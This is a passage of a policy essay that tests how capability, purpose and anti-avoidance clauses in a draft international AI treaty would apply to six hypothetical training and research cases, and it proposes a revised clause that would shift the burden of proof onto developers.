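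- **A medical system.** A hospital trains a system from scratch that diagnoses eye disease better than specialists do. It can do nothing else.
- **A university paper.** Researchers publish a method that cuts the computation needed for training to a tenth. They have not built a large model with it.
- **An unfamiliar method.** A small group works on ordinary processors with a technique that has little in common with present machine learning. It says privately that it wants a general system better than any in use, but its program can't yet do much.

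In the table, "caught" means that the words of the clause apply if the facts are as described. It does not imply that anyone could prove those facts.

| Case | Equivalent capability | Purpose | Anti-avoidance | Fact that must be proved | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient run | Caught | Not caught | Not caught | The model matches the reference systems | The laboratory and the technical body |
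| Twelve runs | Caught | Disputed | Disputed | How much the model improved, and why the company trained it in stages | The technical body has reports of the runs; the company has its plans |
| New software | Disputed | Caught | Not caught | Whether the software is part of the system, and what the developer wanted from it | The developer, apart from its advertising |
| Medical system | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught | The system's abilities stop at one field | The hospital, and anyone it lets test the system |
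| University paper | Not caught | Disputed | Not caught | What the researchers were trying to achieve | The university and its funders; the paper is public |
| Unfamiliar method | Not caught | Caught | Not caught | The group wants a more capable general system | The members of the group |

The three clauses give the same result only for the medical system. None of them restricts it, which is correct, and neither does the MIRI draft, which has exceptions for medical work.

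The agreement is less reassuring if the system's one field is virology instead of eye disease. A system that designed dangerous viruses better than any specialist would still lack general capability, so none of the three clauses, on an ordinary reading, would cover it. Scher and colleagues expect the technical body to test declared models for dangerous abilities in particular domains. None of the sample clauses attaches a prohibition to those tests, so the drafter would need to add one.

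### Before and after there is a system to test

The capability clause covers the efficient run because the laboratory has a finished, capable system, but the purpose clause does not, because the laboratory never meant to build one so capable. The results are reversed for the unfamiliar method, where the group has the aim but no capable system. A treaty with only one of these clauses would therefore miss one of the two projects.

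Under the MIRI draft, the technical body already gets most of the evidence about the efficient run, because the laboratory has to report the run in detail and the body may ask for copies of the model during training and at the end. The capability clause is useful if the surprising ability appears only in the finished model, when the technical body can no longer pause the run.

Most other governments would see much less of this evidence than the United States and China. Under Scher and colleagues' text, they may get no more than a summary of the test results, and they need the owner's agreement to examine a model they did not train. The Director-General may release more if that seems necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. A smaller country asked to support sanctions against the laboratory's government might reasonably want more than a summary first.

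The purpose clause would begin to apply to the laboratory if, after discovering what it had, it kept training the model in order to go further. Until then, its honest mistake is a complete defense under that clause.

The unfamiliar method exposes a weakness in the draft's numerical limits. Scher and colleagues define AI broadly, and they warn that an agreement covering only machine learning might encourage researchers to develop something else. But their limits apply only to training that optimizes an AI's parameters, which they describe as specifying how information moves through a neural network. A program that learns without a neural network may have no parameters in this sense, so its developers could argue that the cap does not apply, even at 10^25 FLOP. The drafters probably did not intend this result, since their definition of a training run also mentions "other search/learning methods".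 Removing the reference to neural networks would make clear that the cap applies, without the need for a backstop.

Article VIII may also apply, because it covers research in other kinds of AI. The commentary mentions brain-inspired AI, fast genetic algorithms (which improve programs by a process resembling natural selection) and the older approach of writing rules of reasoning by hand. However, it describes restricting such work only if it seems likely to lead to superintelligence, and nobody can say that with much confidence about a program that barely works. Article I forbids seeking superintelligence, but the group wants a better general system, not one able to destroy humanity. The purpose clause's main advantage over the existing draft is that it covers this more modest aim.

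Proving a breach is a separate problem. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing misuse of chips that inspectors already monitor, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They argue that as the computation needed for a breach falls, the search for hidden chips will fail first. Satellites can reliably find facilities that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI searched public sources only for large facilities and located ones that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips.

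Those figures concern specialised AI chips, which are the easier case. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude ordinary processors and consumer graphics chips from their analysis, and leave open whether anyone could use them to break an agreement. They argue that inspectors who track every new AI chip from the factory need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. That argument does not extend to ordinary processors. Article VI of the MIRI draft does not restrict their sale between parties, so the untracked supply would grow every year.

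The draft's definition of AI chips can include hardware repurposed for AI, and a large enough collection would then have to be declared. But an inspector who didn't already know about the group's work would not recognize its computers as unusual, so the case against the group would again depend on insiders or intercepted messages.

### Changes to a model that is already legal

The MIRI draft does not add the company's twelve runs together, even though they total 1.08 × 10^24 FLOP, which is nearly eleven times the post-training limit and slightly above the cap for a new model.

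An objecting government could point out that the definition of a training run includes "iterative self-play or curriculum training", in which a model goes through a series of stages. If the company planned all twelve runs at the start, they look much like one such process. The argument would be weaker if the company really did wait for its customers' requests, and very weak if twelve unrelated groups had each trained the version that the previous group published.

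The company would have difficulty reaching its twelfth run, though. Each run exceeds 10^22 FLOP, so American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing, and Scher and colleagues' draft lets either refuse without specifying the permitted grounds. An inspector who noticed the growing total could refuse the third run. A backstop would matter if the inspectors didn't notice, or if each run were too small to need approval, as in the divided-run example from the tax comparison.

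Under the capability clause, the company would lose its exemption because it had made the model more capable, whatever its reason for training in stages. The original model is public, so testers can run both versions on the same tasks, and a large improvement would be detectable despite the usual test error.

Under the same wording, the hospital would also lose its exemption if it had adapted a powerful open model to diagnose eye disease instead of starting from scratch, because the adapted model would be slightly more capable than the original. This would happen even if the hospital had used a tiny fraction of the post-training that the draft allows. Two hospitals with equally good and equally harmless products could be treated differently because of how they built them. The longer wording proposed earlier largely avoids this by banning only systems better than the strongest existing ones.

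The new software raises a different question, because the model has not changed. The developer will say that an exempt model remains exempt. The accuser will reply that customers use the model and the software together, so the combination is the "AI system". The accuser has the better argument, since the MIRI draft defines AI as a computational system that performs certain tasks, and the software helps perform them. Software can have a large effect on performance, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. But the sample clause does not define "system", so a drafter who wants to cover this case should define it to include the tools and software that people use with a model.

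The existing drafts deal with such software poorly. Both define "methods used to create frontier models" in a way that leaves out anything that does not change a model's parameters, such as prompting. The consequences differ:

- In the November 2025 text, Article VIII never uses the defined term, so the exclusion has no effect there. The article's relevant example covers only improvements to methods for training. The technical body could still treat the software as restricted research under the article's opening words if it materially advanced toward superintelligence.
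- In the website version for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the research article does use the term, so the exclusion applies. Yet the same article restricts improvements in the efficiency of AI "use", and its notes say that the ban needs to cover advances in running finished models. The exclusion and the notes are hard to reconcile.

Both versions restrict research, so a developer who combined well-known techniques might fall outside them anyway. The technical body might also be unable to demand a test, because Article XIII of the November text covers models that come from declared training or post-training, and this model has had neither since the treaty began. The gap is probably an oversight, since Scher and colleagues anticipate better prompting in their notes to that article. Adding "and any other model whose performance has substantially increased" would close it.

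Scher and colleagues chose to concentrate on training partly because, as of August 2025, just running existing models did not obviously seem able to bring superintelligence much closer. That judgement looks doubtful after METR's 2026 review of Anthropic, which attributed most of the company's faster progress to its use of AI. Scher and colleagues say that controlling how people use finished models would require more invasive measures.

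The purpose clause most clearly covers the software, because the developer wanted a more capable general assistant and said so in its advertisements. But many other companies that sell AI assistants do the same, and the clause applies to all of them, whether or not they succeed. It might even cover an office worker who writes better standing instructions for a chatbot. Of the three clauses, it covers the most ordinary work, and the software case suggests that much of this coverage serves no useful purpose.

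The anti-avoidance clause does not apply, because the developer has not arranged any training. This holds even if the developer turned to software because the treaty forbade further training. Switching to a permitted activity in response to a rule is not in itself avoidance, and the MIRI draft is intended to let people keep using old models.

### A method without a model

None of the sample clauses clearly covers the university paper. The capability clause applies to systems, and the researchers have not built a significant one. The anti-avoidance clause does not apply because they wanted to save money, not to stay under a limit. They could argue that the purpose clause does not apply either, because they worked on a method, not on "an AI system", and wanted cheaper training rather than more capable models. The second argument is not very convincing, since a developer with a fixed budget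 can use a cheaper method to train a better model, but the clause's coverage would still be open to dispute.

The MIRI draft's Article VIII handles this case better. A tenfold saving is larger than the estimated saving from the transformer, so it should count as a "dramatic" reduction on any sensible reading. Nobody would have to prove a motive, and the main evidence is in the paper.

The consequences depend on whether the research division bans the work or merely requires monitoring. If it bans the work, governments must not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it either. The list is long so that people cannot escape responsibility by dividing the work between countries. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third.

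Article VIII works best before a method is published. Afterwards, anyone can read the paper, so the useful controls are the ones on training. The list of approved techniques would keep the method out of declared runs. But unless the technical body lowered the reporting threshold, a developer who stayed below 10^22 FLOP could now achieve what used to take almost 10^23.

The capability clause becomes relevant when somebody uses the method. A developer could now train a model with 10^23 FLOP that matches systems that used to take 10^24. This developer would be in the same legal position as the laboratory with the efficient run, except that it had read the paper and would struggle to claim the result was unexpected.

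### Mending the anti-avoidance clause

The anti-avoidance clause is the weakest of the three. It catches none of the cases outright, and in the only one where it might apply, inspectors could already have stopped the company. These cases understate its value a little, because it is mainly useful against arrangements nobody has thought of, which a drafter can't list. Even so, it should handle twelve runs on one model more reliably than it does.

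The anti-circumvention clause's most serious fault is that the accuser has to prove a motive from documents the company holds. The obvious fix is to add all the training runs together and ignore the motive, as suggested earlier for a divided run. That works well when one developer does all the training, but many people may train an open model in turn, with no reliable record of what each did. The last group to train it could exceed the limit because of training that strangers did earlier.

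The World Trade Organization's rule on farm exports offers another solution, since it shifts the burden of proof once a country exceeds its commitment. A revised clause could use the total amount of training in the same way:

> **Illustration, revised.** If a main purpose of an arrangement is to keep training below a limit in Article IV, the Parties shall treat it as the training run it replaces. If one developer, or several acting together, gives the same model more total training than that limit allows for one run, the Parties shall presume this purpose unless the developer or developers show another sufficient reason for dividing the work.

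The company's first two runs total 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, so the presumption would arise with the second. The technical body could see this from its own reports and ask for an explanation before the inspectors approved the run. A customer contract signed after the first run ended would be good evidence for the company, and a budget that had provided for all twelve runs from the beginning would be good evidence against it.

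The change takes the benefit of the doubt away from developers. A developer with untidy records and an innocent reason would have won under the original clause, because the accuser could not prove otherwise, but would lose under the revised one. Every group that trains a model repeatedly would also have to record why. The revised clause is less certain than adding up the runs, since a company with a good enough explanation could continue past the limit. If twelve unrelated groups gave the model the same total amount of training, the presumption would apply only if the accuser could show that they had acted together.
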